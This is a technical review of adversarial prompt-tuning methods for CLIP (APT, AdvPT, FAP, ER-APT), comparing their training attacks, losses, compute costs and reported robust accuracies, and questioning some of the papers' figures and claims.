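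Li and colleagues suggest that APT may have learned something that people have no words for, since it defends against changes people cannot see. They also doubt the word lookup itself, because nobody has established how close a vector must be to a word to share its meaning. The distances in their list range from 0.67 to 2.21, and the furthest word is "popefrancis", for the texture dataset DTD. The lookup is therefore weak evidence about what the context does, and a user cannot check a learned context by reading it.

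### What training costs

The attack accounts for most of the work in the image encoder. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass. The update then needs a forward pass of both encoders and a backward pass of the text encoder. It needs no backward pass of the image encoder, because the context has no influence on the image vector. With three attack steps, one iteration takes:

- four forward and three backward passes of the image encoder;
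- one forward and one backward pass of the text encoder, for all $K$ prompts.

Fine-tuning the image encoder against the same three-step attack would take four forward and four backward passes of that encoder. APT saves one of these eight passes but adds work in the text encoder. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024), on a related technique for image models without text, likewise notes that prompt tuning reduces the number of trained parameters but not the training time, because the passes still run through the whole model. This weakens the argument that learning a context avoids the heavy computation of adversarial training. APT more clearly saves storage and the memory that fine-tuning needs for the gradients of millions of weights.

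Chen and colleagues measured the computing resources that training actually used on a Quadro RTX 8000 graphics card. They trained on ImageNet's base classes (the classes used for training), with 16 images per class and a budget of 4/255. For comparison, they ran FAP, a method from *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) that learns prompts for the images as well as the text.

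| Method | Trained part | Training time (hours) | Training memory (MB) | Time to classify one image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT | text context | 5.83 | 11,454 | 1.70 |
| FAP | image and text prompts | 11.22 | 19,808 | 1.97 |

FAP took almost twice as long as APT and used 73% more memory. It inserts learned vectors among the image patches and derives the text vectors from them with a linear projection. Each update therefore has to backpropagate through the image encoder as well. FAP's loss also uses both the clean and the attacked version of every image, while APT's uses only the attacked one.

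The total hours understate the difference per epoch. Chen and colleagues list 50 epochs on ImageNet for APT and only 10 for FAP, which works out to about 7 minutes per epoch for APT and 67 for FAP. Some of this gap may be due to other settings, since they ran each method with the settings from its original code.

APT's memory use and training time depend heavily on the number of classes. Every update processes one prompt per class, however few images are in the batch, and the text encoder's intermediate results for every prompt must stay in memory until the backward pass. On DTD, which has 47 classes, Chen and colleagues measured 2,394 MB of memory and about 13 minutes of training. With the larger ViT-L/14 model, training on the same dataset took 9,190 MB and 57 minutes.

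## How does AdvPT learn from a stored set of attacked images?

AdvPT attacks every training image once, stores the resulting image vectors, and then fits the context to them without using the image encoder again. Zhang and colleagues first posted the method in November 2023 and published it in 2024 at ECCV, a computer vision conference. Like APT, its name stands for Adversarial Prompt Tuning. Unlike APT, it produced gains on standard encoders, mostly because of the attack it uses for training and testing.

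### Filling the embedding bank

For each training image $x$, AdvPT runs ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 to find

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. An image vector is not a probability distribution, so the attack presumably applies a softmax over the coordinates of both vectors first. The attack also has to start from a slightly randomised image, because at $x' = x$ the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD would never change the image.

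The formula contains no label, class name or prompt. The attack pushes the image's vector away from its original position, in the direction that increases the divergence most. AdvPT then runs the attacked image through the encoder and stores the resulting vector. Zhang and colleagues call the stored set an *adversarial embedding bank*. It is a table with one row per training image and, for ViT-B/16, 512 columns.

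The attack uses no text, so one bank works for any context. A user can try several context lengths or learning rates without attacking the images again.

### Fitting the context

The prompt is CoOp's, with a unified context of 32 vectors in front of the class name. For ViT-B/16 that makes 16,384 learned numbers, twice as many as in a unified APT context of 16 vectors. Let $e'_n$ be the stored vector of image $n$ and $y_n$ its class. AdvPT minimises the same cross-entropy loss $L$ as APT, with the $N$ stored vectors in place of freshly attacked images:

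$$\min_{v} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} L(e'_n, t(v), y_n)$$

Each update runs all $K$ prompts through the text encoder and compares the resulting vectors with a batch of stored vectors in a single matrix multiplication. The gradient for the context has the same form as in APT.

In APT, the attacked vector changes along with the context. In AdvPT it stays the same, so the min-max problem of adversarial training becomes ordinary minimisation over a fixed, labelled dataset. AdvPT also separates the attack from the text more fully than the fixed-prompt variant of APT, whose attack still uses some text.

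The stored vectors also stay as distorted as the attack left them. *NAP-Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to AdvPT by partly the same team, measured how far an attack moved CLIP's image vectors. The average distance was 8.67 with the template and 8.63 with AdvPT.

### What the bank saves

Adversarial training of the image encoder with ten-step PGD takes 22 passes through the encoder per image in every epoch, 20 for the attack and two for the update. AdvPT also takes about 22 passes per image, 20 for the attack and two to compute the clean and final attacked vectors, but it does this only once.

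The reduction in encoder passes therefore depends on the number of epochs. *ProCAP* (2026), a later paper on prompt learning, lists 2,944 images in the usual training split of OxfordPets and 1.28 million in ImageNet's. AdvPT trains for 100 epochs on OxfordPets. With the full split, it would need about 65,000 passes through the image encoder, compared with 6.5 million for 100 epochs of adversarial training, and the bank would take up about 6 megabytes. On ImageNet, AdvPT trains for only five epochs, so the bank reduces the number of passes by a factor of five, and attacking each image once still takes about 28 million.

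AdvPT still has to run the text encoder during training, since the text vectors change with every update. Larger batches reduce this work because they require fewer updates per epoch. Stored image vectors take so little memory that Zhang and colleagues could use batches of 512 on ImageNet, which means running the 1,000 prompts through the text encoder about 2,500 times per epoch. With APT's batches of 32, it would be about 40,000 times.

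Zhang and colleagues compared the training time of AdvPT, including the time to build the bank, with that of ten-step adversarial training of the weights on Pets, using equal batch sizes. On ViT-B/16, AdvPT reached about 42% robust accuracy in roughly half an hour, while adversarial training stayed between about 3% and 6% over about seven hours. On ViT-L/14, AdvPT reached about 69% in little more than an hour, while adversarial training reached about 12% at best after 22 hours. Fast AT, a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training, was much quicker than the ten-step version but still far behind AdvPT.

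They derive an efficiency advantage of more than 100 times from this comparison. They seem to have multiplied a tenfold saving in time by a tenfold difference in accuracy, and the second factor is doubtful. Without any defence, the same two encoders had robust accuracies of 24.4% and 50.3% on Pets under the paper's main test attack. If the timing experiment also used that attack, adversarial training made the model much less robust than no training did. Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on a small dataset can severely reduce its accuracy even without attacks, as CoOp's experiment on ImageNet showed. An encoder already made robust on ImageNet would have been a fairer comparison.

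A later timing suggests a smaller speedup. In *NAP-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues trained AdvPT and TeCoA on Pets for the same number of epochs, with the same batch size and type of graphics card. AdvPT took 34 minutes and TeCoA took 123, about 3.6 times as long.

### What the attacker knows

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and weights of both encoders and can alter the image within the budget. The attacker cannot alter the text and does not know that the defender has tuned the prompt, so an attack that needs text would use the hand-written template.

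Two white-box attacks fit this description:

- **Embedding-space PGD** takes 40 steps to increase the KL divergence between the clean and attacked image vectors. It is a longer version of the attack that fills the bank, and uses only the image encoder.
- **AutoAttack** increases the loss that CLIP computes from images and text together, so it needs both encoders and a prompt.

The test budget is 16/255, twice the training budget and four times the larger of APT's two budgets. An earlier version of the paper left out AutoAttack on the grounds that it needs a classification layer.

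In *NAP-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues call AdvPT's threat model "restricted" and describe the attacker as having access only to the image encoder. This description fits the embedding-space attack but not AutoAttack. Neither attack tests whether the gains hold against an attacker who knows the learned prompt.

### Results on standard encoders

The table shows accuracy (%) for the standard ViT-B/16 encoder, with robust accuracy at 16/255. It omits the column for the template's accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 0.0% on every dataset.

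| Dataset | Clean, template | Clean, AdvPT | PGD, template | PGD, AdvPT | AutoAttack, AdvPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 44.4 | 67.9 | 11.1 | 39.7 | 28.9 |
| EuroSAT | 47.8 | 68.1 | 22.2 | 55.4 | 27.5 |
| Flowers102 | 71.4 | 87.6 | 6.4 | 37.4 | 23.3 |
| UCF101 | 66.7 | 77.0 | 9.1 | 27.2 | 18.5 |
| SUN397 | 62.6 | 70.7 | 14.7 | 35.7 | 17.6 |
| ImageNet | 66.1 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 19.9 | 11.0 |
| OxfordPets | 89.1 | 91.3 | 24.4 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
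| Food101 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 14.0 | 38.8 | 4.4 |
| Average | 66.8 | 77.0 | 13.6 | 37.0 | 17.3 |

Under embedding-space PGD, AdvPT gained 13 to 33 points. The ImageNet figures come from only 1,000 test images, one per class, so the 19.9% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, far less than the gain. Clean accuracy also rose on every dataset except Food101, although AdvPT trains only on attacked images. The context still learns from the labels which distinctions matter in each dataset, much as in CoOp.

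### Why the template scores 13.6% under one attack and 0.0% under the other

A budget of 16/255 is very large for a standard encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced a standard ViT-L/14 to 0.0% accuracy with a budget of 2/255. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, embedding-space PGD had eight times that budget, but the same architecture still averaged 29.9% accuracy with the templates.

This is because embedding-space PGD looks only for a large change $\Delta$ in the image's vector, without aiming at a wrong class. Much of that change may be at right angles to $d_c$ or even widen the score gap. AutoAttack looks for a $\Delta$ that makes $\langle \Delta, d_c \rangle$, the change in the gap, strongly negative. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, where the direction is (1, 0.25), moving the first coordinate by +0.6 or −0.6 moves the vector equally far, but only the −0.6 move narrows the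 gap and could make the answer wrong.

This also helps to explain why AdvPT gained so much on encoders where APT gained nothing. On a standard encoder, APT's attack on the current context can close almost any gap the context opens. The distortions in AdvPT's bank stay fixed as the context changes, so the context can adapt to whatever they have in common, and the embedding-space attack used at test time produces distortions of the same kind.

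### What remains under AutoAttack

AdvPT was not trained on AutoAttack, so the 17.3% robust accuracy that remains under it needs a different explanation. The table lists datasets from the highest AutoAttack accuracy to the lowest, and the gain in clean accuracy falls in exactly the same order, from 23.5 points on DTD to −1.7 on Food101. The order also matches on ViT-L/14, where Pets and Food101 tie for last at 3.3%.

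AutoAttack's published code may explain this. It attacks only the images that the target model classifies correctly and returns the others unchanged. If Zhang and colleagues ran it against CLIP with the template, every image that CLIP misclassifies with the template but classifies correctly with AdvPT would count as robust without having been attacked. On DTD, such images must make up at least 23.5% of the test set, which is most of the 28.9% that AdvPT scored.

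The mismatch between the attacker's template and the learned context probably explains some of the rest, as in the six-prompt experiment by Li and colleagues. Both explanations hold only if the attacker does not use the learned context.

The larger encoder also loses its advantage under AutoAttack. With AdvPT, ViT-L/14 averaged 52.2% under embedding-space PGD, 15 points more than ViT-B/16, but 15.3% under AutoAttack, two points less than ViT-B/16.

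Zhang and colleagues also tested RAP, a black-box attack that computes the perturbation on a different network (here a ResNet-50) and relies on it transferring to the target model. On ViT-B/16, average accuracy under RAP rose from 50.3% with the template to 59.6% with AdvPT, a gain of about nine points, while clean accuracy rose by ten. Both prompts kept roughly three quarters of their clean accuracy, so the learned context was hardly more resistant to RAP than the template, and AdvPT's gain under attack came mostly from its higher clean accuracy.

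### Is it the attacked images that help?

Unlike the template, AdvPT learns from attacked, labelled images of the target dataset. CoOp also learns from labelled images, but they are not attacked. Zhang and colleagues found AdvPT significantly more robust than CoOp under attack and slightly less accurate on clean images, with a smaller drop in clean accuracy on ViT-L/14. Since both methods use the same form of prompt, this comparison is the most direct evidence that training on attacked embeddings makes a difference.

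The second control is a linear probe, a linear layer trained on CLIP's image vectors, also without attacks. The table gives average accuracy (%) for ViT-B/16 on the seven datasets other than ImageNet. The attack is 40-step PGD at 16/255.

| Classifier | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | 66.9 | 14.6 |
| Linear probe | 86.9 | 7.5 |
| AdvPT | 78.1 | 39.4 |

The probe had by far the best clean accuracy but the worst robust accuracy, and it was less robust than the template on six of the seven datasets. Extra data and better clean accuracy therefore do not explain AdvPT's gain under this attack. The embedding-space attack uses no text or classifier, so all three rows should be based on essentially the same attacked images, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled.

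The probe does not show that the text encoder contributes anything. Testing that would require training a linear layer directly on the embedding bank. If that layer did as well as AdvPT, the benefit would come from the attacked vectors alone, and the text would be just one way of setting the weights.

### Combining AdvPT with input purification

AdvPT leaves the image alone, so a user can clean the image first and then classify it with the learned context. Zhang and colleagues tried this with DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it again with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into pictures), and with random rescaling, which is much faster. They did not retrain the context for purified images. These are average robust accuracies (%) over the eight datasets, for ViT-B/16 under embedding-space PGD at 16/255:

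| Purification | Template | AdvPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 37.0 |
| DiffPure | 56.3 | 69.6 |
| Random rescaling | 58.8 | 74.5 |

Randomly resizing the image raised the template's accuracy more than AdvPT alone did. Using both brought accuracy to within three points of the 77.0% that AdvPT reaches on clean images. Some combinations raised accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. On Flowers102, the template scored 6.4%. A third purifier, based on super-resolution, added 7.4 points, AdvPT added 31.0, and the two together added 54.0.

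Under AutoAttack, DiffPure averaged 53.2% with the template and 67.9% with AdvPT. AdvPT also has a ten-point advantage on clean images, so better clean accuracy could account for much of this gain of about 15 points. The attacks, which did not account for the learned context, also appear to target CLIP without the purifier. If so, the high scores may partly reflect how easily rescaling or added noise disrupts a perturbation that was not designed to withstand it.

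## Which attack should produce the training images?

AdvPT attacks each image once, without using any text. APT attacks each image again in every epoch, using the current context as the attack prompt. Li and colleagues chose this prompt after comparing three options in an ablation, an experiment that varies one part of a method at a time. Later work varied the loss and the way the perturbation is found.

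### Three attack prompts

Let $t$ be the prompts built from the current context, and $t^*$ the template "a photo of a [CLASS]". The three attacks are

$$\text{fixed template:} \quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, t^*, y)$$

$$\text{current prompt:} \quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, t, y)$$

$$\text{joint:} \quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon,\; \delta'} L(x + \delta, t + \delta', y)$$

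If the attack uses a fixed prompt template, neither the prompt nor the image encoder changes during training. A user could therefore attack each image once and reuse the attacked image's embedding, as AdvPT does with its embedding bank.

The joint attack also changes the prompt's word embeddings, including those of the class name. The change $\delta'$ starts at zero, and each PGD step adds the gradient of the loss multiplied by a text step size $\alpha'$. The size of $\delta'$ has no limit, so $\alpha'$ largely determines how far the prompt moves. After the attack, APT discards $\delta'$ and trains the unmodified context on the attacked image, so the text perturbation affects training only by changing the image PGD produces.

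The table shows the number of encoder passes per update with three attack steps, and the average accuracy (%) over the eleven datasets. Li and colleagues used 16 context vectors, 16 images per class and a perturbation budget of 4/255, and measured robust accuracy with 100-step PGD. The hand-written templates reach 33.0% clean accuracy and 10.3% robust accuracy.

| Training attack | Image encoder, forward / backward | Text encoder, forward / backward | Unified, clean | Unified, robust | Class-specific, clean | Class-specific, robust |
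|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, vectors stored | 0 / 0 once stored | 1 / 1 | 44.42 | 12.30 | 43.52 | 11.13 |
| Current prompt | 4 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 51.06 | 20.19 | 54.21 | 20.68 |
| Joint, α′ = 0.001 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 51.60 | 20.25 | 54.24 | 20.69 |
| Joint, α′ = 0.01 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 52.01 | 19.99 | 54.25 | 20.66 |
| Joint, α′ = 0.1 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 53.31 | 17.99 | 55.10 | 19.42 |

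For the unified context, training on the fixed attack gave almost two thirds of the clean accuracy gain from training on the current prompt, but only a fifth of the robust accuracy gain. It made the classifier more accurate on clean images but no harder to attack. Robust accuracy was 31% of clean accuracy with the templates, 28% after training on the fixed attack and 40% after training on the current prompt.

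The joint attack with the smallest text step is practically the same as attacking the current prompt, but it quadruples the work in the text encoder. On ImageNet, where every pass covers 1,000 prompts, that is a lot of extra computation for 0.06 points of robustness. With the largest text step, clean accuracy was 2.3 points higher than with the current-prompt attack, and robust accuracy was 2.2 points lower. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in robustness to prompts moving too far from the originals. PGD then attacks a prompt that the model does not use, which is also the problem with the fixed template.

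### Why a stale attack teaches so little

As in the six-prompt experiment, an attack aimed at the template's direction $d'$ lowers the gap along the context's direction $d$ by about $\varepsilon \langle \text{sign}(J^\top d'), J^\top d \rangle$. Training on stored images rewards any context that makes this number small. The number is small when all the pixel effects $J^\top d$ are small, which is real robustness. But it can also be small because some of the effects have the opposite sign from the template's, so that the attacker's changes cancel out.

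An image might have only two pixel values, whose effects on the template's gap are (2, 1). The attack lowers both values by $\varepsilon$, which shrinks the gap by $3\varepsilon$. If training then finds a context with effects (2, −2), the stored attack changes this context's gap by $-2\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon = 0$, so the context looks perfectly robust in training. But a new attack that lowers the first value and raises the second by $\varepsilon$ shrinks the gap by $4\varepsilon$, more than the stored attack shrank the template's gap. An attack on the current prompt would find this weakness in the next batch.

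Attacks that use a fixed template are weaker against contexts trained by APT. Li and colleagues attacked a unified context trained on all the available images. Its robust accuracy was 35.3% when the attack used the prompt "a photo of a" and 24.8% when the attack used the context itself. Many images attacked through the template are therefore no longer difficult once the context has changed, and easy images barely affect its training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) raises a similar concern about training the image encoder with a fixed template, noting that an attack computed for "dog" may not work against "a barking animal".

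Staleness may be only part of the explanation. With stored perturbations, the context is also trained on the same perturbed version of each image for up to 200 epochs, whereas a new attack each epoch varies the image. Recomputing the perturbations every ten epochs, for example, would help separate the two effects, with a tenth as many attacks as recomputing them every epoch. Li and colleagues tested no such schedule, so the ablation does not show how often the perturbations need to be recomputed.

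Attacking the current prompt is still the usual choice. Chen and colleagues did so in 2026, using APT's three steps and cross-entropy loss, even though they argue that training on this attack lets the context learn the attack algorithm's own perturbation patterns. If they are right, a more varied attack should help.

### ER-APT: evolving a population of attacks

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, make two objections to training on PGD. CLIP's loss is highly nonlinear, so following a single gradient may miss the region where the loss is highest. They also argue that examples from a single gradient direction are too alike, so the prompts overfit to one pattern of attack. Their method, ER-APT, combines PGD with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best of several candidates and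 produces new ones by altering and mixing them. (MoAPT, the extension of APT by Zhao and colleagues, varies the contexts instead.)

For each training image, ER-APT starts with nine random perturbations within the budget and repeats the following steps:

1. **Gradient step.** Each of the nine perturbations takes one PGD step.
2. **Selection.** ER-APT computes the loss for each perturbation and keeps the three with the highest loss.
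3. **Mutation.** It copies these three and adds random noise of up to a tenth of the budget to every pixel value.
4. **Crossover.** It makes three more perturbations, each a randomly weighted average of two of the selected ones.

The three selected, three mutated and three mixed perturbations form the next population. The last round stops after selection, and the prompts are trained on the three remaining images. Jia and colleagues use only two rounds, to match the two-step PGD of FAP, the earlier method that learns prompts for both images and text. Mutation and crossover therefore happen once, and much of ER-APT's attack consists of running PGD from nine starting points and keeping the best results.

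ER-APT also changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy during training. Its loss is

$$\alpha \, L_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x), p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the KL divergence between the class probabilities for the clean and attacked images. FAP fixes the weights at 1 and 1.5, apart from a further factor in its second term. ER-APT keeps these values for the first two epochs and then adjusts them. Let $r_c$ be the clean term in the current epoch divided by its value in the previous one, and $r_a$ the same ratio for the KL term. The weights are

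$$\alpha = 2 \cdot \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_a}}, \qquad \beta = 3 \cdot \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_a}}$$

at the default temperature of 1. If the clean term fell to 90% of its previous value and the KL term to 80%, $\alpha$ would be 1.05 and $\beta$ 1.43. The term that is improving more slowly gets more weight, but the adjustment is usually small.

### How much does the evolutionary search add?

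Jia and colleagues trained with 16 images per class on a standard ViT-B/32 encoder and tested with 100-step PGD, using a perturbation bound of 1/255 in both training and testing. These are their average accuracies (%) on the base classes used for training and on new classes.

| Method | Base, clean | Base, robust | New, clean | New, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 18.21 | 3.80 | 13.99 | 3.07 |
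| FAP | 70.52 | 38.05 | 49.58 | 21.86 |
| ER-APT | 71.76 | 41.81 | 53.88 | 26.29 |

ER-APT is 38 points more robust than APT on the base classes, but FAP is already 34 points more robust than APT with ordinary PGD. FAP and ER-APT both learn image prompts and use a loss with a clean term. APT does neither, and it needs a robust encoder to work. The table therefore does not show how training with evolved attacks would affect a text context on a robust encoder.

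The APT figures also look unreliable. After training on 16 ImageNet images per class, APT has a clean ImageNet accuracy of 52.63% in one of the paper's tables and 12.23% in another. The only stated difference in training is the number of epochs, ten for the first table and five for the second, and no other method's accuracy changes by more than two points.

FAP is the better comparison, since it has the same prompt design, encoder and budget as ER-APT. ER-APT's advantage of 3.8 points on base classes and 4.4 on new ones comes from the evolutionary search and the changing weights together. Removing either lowered almost every score, and removing the search lowered scores more. However, FAP's robust accuracy varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points on base classes and 2.6 on new ones. When Jia and colleagues trained on all classes, the advantage was only 1.6 points.

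It is also unclear whether diversity causes the gain. On three datasets, increasing the population from 9 to 15 left average robust accuracy at 48.7%, and a population of 6 reached 47.9%. The ablation removes the entire search, so it does not separate the effect of mutation and crossover from that of having nine starting points. Comparing ER-APT with nine independent PGD runs would separate the two.

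Jia and colleagues also support diversity with a theorem that if the average loss over the population is at most $\gamma$, and the loss changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, then the loss at any perturbation within $\eta$ of a member is at most $\gamma + C\eta$. This does not follow, because an average of $\gamma$ allows one of nine members to have a loss of up to $9\gamma$. Nine perturbations also cannot cover all possible attacks unless $\eta$ is at least as large as $\varepsilon$, the budget on individual pixel values. An attacker can choose nine pixel values and move each one at least $\varepsilon$ away from its value in a different one of the nine perturbations.

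The AutoAttack results need the most caution. Jia and colleagues report averages of 40.7% for ER-APT and 37.5% for FAP. But on ImageNet they report 41.9% for FAP under AutoAttack and 22.9% under 100-step PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. The original FAP paper by Zhou and colleagues reports 14.0% on ImageNet at the same budget, using only two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

ER-APT seems to add only modestly to training time. On the four datasets that Jia and colleagues timed, it took 1.42 to 1.68 times as long as FAP, ranging from 27 minutes instead of 19 on OxfordPets to 42 instead of 25 on Caltech101. The increase is surprisingly small for an attack that needs nine times as many gradients, perhaps because the GPU processes the nine perturbations in parallel. It could be much larger on hardware that small batches already keep fully busy.

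### How many steps?

All these methods use far fewer attack steps in training than in testing. APT trains with three steps, FAP and ER-APT train with two, and all three papers test with 100. None of them varies only the number of training steps, so there is little evidence that two or three is the best choice. TeCoA switches from two steps to ten, but it also changes the number of epochs.

Training a text context may require fewer attack steps than training an encoder. Training all of a network's weights can make short attacks miss adversarial images by changing how the network's output responds to each pixel. Training a text context can't change the image encoder's derivatives $J$, so it has fewer ways to cause this problem. This is a reason to test short attacks, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient.

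Training on images as strong as AutoAttack's is another untested option. Li, Zhou, Jia, Chen and their colleagues all use AutoAttack only for testing. The obvious obstacle is compute. Li and colleagues reduced the ImageNet test set to 5,000 images for AutoAttack because the full set took too much computation, while training APT on ImageNet with 16 images per class uses 800,000 attacked images. To test whether a better attack helps without running the full ensemble, training could use just AutoAttack's version of PGD, either for a few steps or only in the last epochs.

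### Which training budget?

Li and colleagues always tested APT at the budget they used to train it. Zhou and colleagues did the same with FAP at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Robust accuracy fell as the budget grew, and they concluded that prompt tuning needs more data to resist larger attacks. But the test attacks grew along with the training attacks, so the experiment can't show which training budget is best against, say, a 2/255 attack.

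AdvPT uses different attack budgets for training and testing, but Zhang and colleagues do not compare this combination with others. The closest evidence is Schlarmann and colleagues' comparison of encoders, in which training at 4/255 instead of 2/255 improved FARE's robustness to attacks at 2/255 but not TeCoA's.

A large perturbation budget in training may work less well for a context than for an encoder. When an attack moves an image's vector too far for any context to help, the probability of the true class stays near zero, so the image's cross-entropy gradient keeps almost full weight in every epoch. That gradient competes with those from images the context could still protect. A smaller training budget would produce fewer images that no context can help, but it might not prepare the context for the test attack. Researchers could settle the question by training contexts at several budgets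 on one robust encoder and testing each context at all of those budgets.

### Which loss?

The attack and the training can use different losses. APT uses cross-entropy for both. FAP's attack increases the KL divergence between the class probabilities for the clean and attacked images, which requires no label. The KL loss is weaker when the model already misclassifies the clean image, because moving the probabilities away from the wrong answer can move them towards the right one. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because it always pushes the probabilities away from the correct class.

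Zhou and colleagues tried a version of FAP's attack that also takes into account how similar the clean and attacked image vectors are. This changed robust accuracy from 38.05% to 38.06% on base classes and from 21.86% to 22.03% on new ones. However, the two attacks are closely related, and Zhou and colleagues compared neither with a cross-entropy attack.

The training loss makes a much bigger difference. TRADES-style losses add a clean term to a KL term, as ER-APT does:

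$$L_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x), p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Zhou and colleagues compared this loss with cross-entropy on attacked images alone, as did Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*. Both groups used ViT-B/32 and learned prompts for images as well as text. The table shows accuracy (%).

| Experiment | Training loss | Clean | Robust |
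|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: standard encoder, base classes of eleven datasets | cross-entropy on attacked images | 57.96 | 30.10 |
| | cross-entropy on clean and attacked images | 48.18 | 26.57 |
| | TRADES-style | 71.20 | 37.70 |
| Yang and colleagues: TeCoA encoder, StanfordCars | cross-entropy on attacked images | 44.35 | 36.70 |
| | cross-entropy on clean images | 74.97 | 8.47 |
| | TRADES-style | 73.88 | 33.24 |

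In both experiments the TRADES-style loss greatly improved clean accuracy, but it raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points on the standard encoder and lowered it by 3.5 points on the robust one. The comparison on the robust encoder covers only one dataset, and its perturbation budget is uncertain. Yang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 35.65% for their full loss here, which matches neither the 26.17% at 4/255 nor the 51.37% at 1/255 in their main results for the same dataset.

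Part of the improvement on the standard encoder probably comes from avoiding failed runs. Zhou and colleagues found that training with cross-entropy on attacked images sometimes stalled early, depending on which few images they had sampled. They could prevent this by training on clean images first or by using a loss with a clean term. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation between runs of 11.7 points for a method that used separate image and text prompts and cross-entropy on attacked images, compared with 0.8 points for FAP.

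The weight $\lambda$ gives some control over the trade-off. In one series of FAP runs, raising it from 1 to 2.5 increased robust accuracy on base classes from 36.3% to 41.4% and reduced clean accuracy from 72.0% to 68.4%. Higher values reduced both. With $\lambda = 2.5$, FAP comes within half a point of ER-APT's robust accuracy on base classes without evolutionary search. However, ER-APT's clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher, and it is also better on new classes.

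None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the loss on a text-only context with a robust encoder. Li and colleagues report results only for cross-entropy. Testing a TRADES-style loss would add little computation to APT. Since the image encoder is frozen and has no learned prompts, a user could compute each clean image's vector once and store it, provided training does not randomly crop or flip the images.

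## How much robustness do a few thousand text parameters buy?

With 16 training images per class, a unified context of 8,192 numbers roughly doubles a robust encoder's accuracy under attack, from 10.3% to 20.2% at a budget of 4/255. Li and colleagues measured this on the classes used to train the context, averaged over the eleven datasets. Results are much worse on classes left out of training.

### From one image per class to all of them

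The table gives average clean and robust accuracy (%) for the TeCoA ViT-B/32 encoder, using 16-vector contexts and a 100-step PGD attack. For ImageNet, "All" includes only 100 images per class.

| Training images per class | Unified, 1/255 | Class-specific, 1/255 | Unified, 4/255 | Class-specific, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (template) | 45.2 / 32.1 | 45.2 / 32.1 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 33.0 / 10.3 |
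| 1 | 51.3 / 35.1 | 39.9 / 26.2 | 33.1 / 11.4 | 28.1 / 8.1 |
| 4 | 58.2 / 40.8 | 54.3 / 37.8 | 41.8 / 15.2 | 41.9 / 14.4 |
| 16 | 66.5 / 49.0 | 66.6 / 49.1 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
| All | 70.9 / 54.3 | 73.5 / 57.1 | 54.9 / 24.8 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

The template's clean accuracy is lower at 4/255 because the encoder trained for that budget has lost more of it.

Li and colleagues say that one image per class is enough for a considerable improvement. This is true of the unified context at 1/255, where training on one image per class adds 6.1 points of clean and 3.0 points of robust accuracy. At 4/255, it adds 0.1 and 1.1 points. Class-specific contexts trained on one image per class are worse than the template at both budgets. They match the unified context at 16 images per class and clearly outperform it with all the data, where they beat the template by 26.4 points of clean and 16.7 points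 of robust accuracy at 4/255.

Even then, the attack at 4/255 changes the prediction on more than half of the images the model had classified correctly, and robust accuracy falls from 27.0% to 22.5% under AutoAttack. At 1/255, robust accuracy rises mostly in proportion to clean accuracy. The template keeps 71% of its clean accuracy under attack, and the unified context trained on all images keeps 77%. At 4/255, the corresponding shares are 31% and 45%.

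The results seem reproducible. When Chen and colleagues trained APT again at 4/255, the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy was 17.4, 21.9 and 29.0 with 1, 4 and 16 images. For the unified contexts in the table, it is 17.0, 22.3 and 28.9.

### Do the attacks matter, or just the labelled images?

Comparing APT with a context trained on clean images, as in CoOp, shows how much of APT's gain comes from having labelled images of the dataset. Li and colleagues compared the two on each dataset, using unified contexts of 16 vectors, 16 images per class and a budget of 4/255. On average, training on attacked images instead of clean ones raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.8.

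Subtracting these differences from APT's averages gives approximate scores for the context trained on clean images. The table also includes the APT variant that attacks each image through the fixed template.

| Training images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (template) | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| Clean | about 54.9 | about 13.3 |
| Attacked through the fixed template | 44.4 | 12.3 |
| Attacked through the current context | 51.1 | 20.2 |

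APT gains ten points of robustness over the template, about three from learning the dataset and seven from training against attacks. Training on the fixed attack did worse on both measures than training on clean images.

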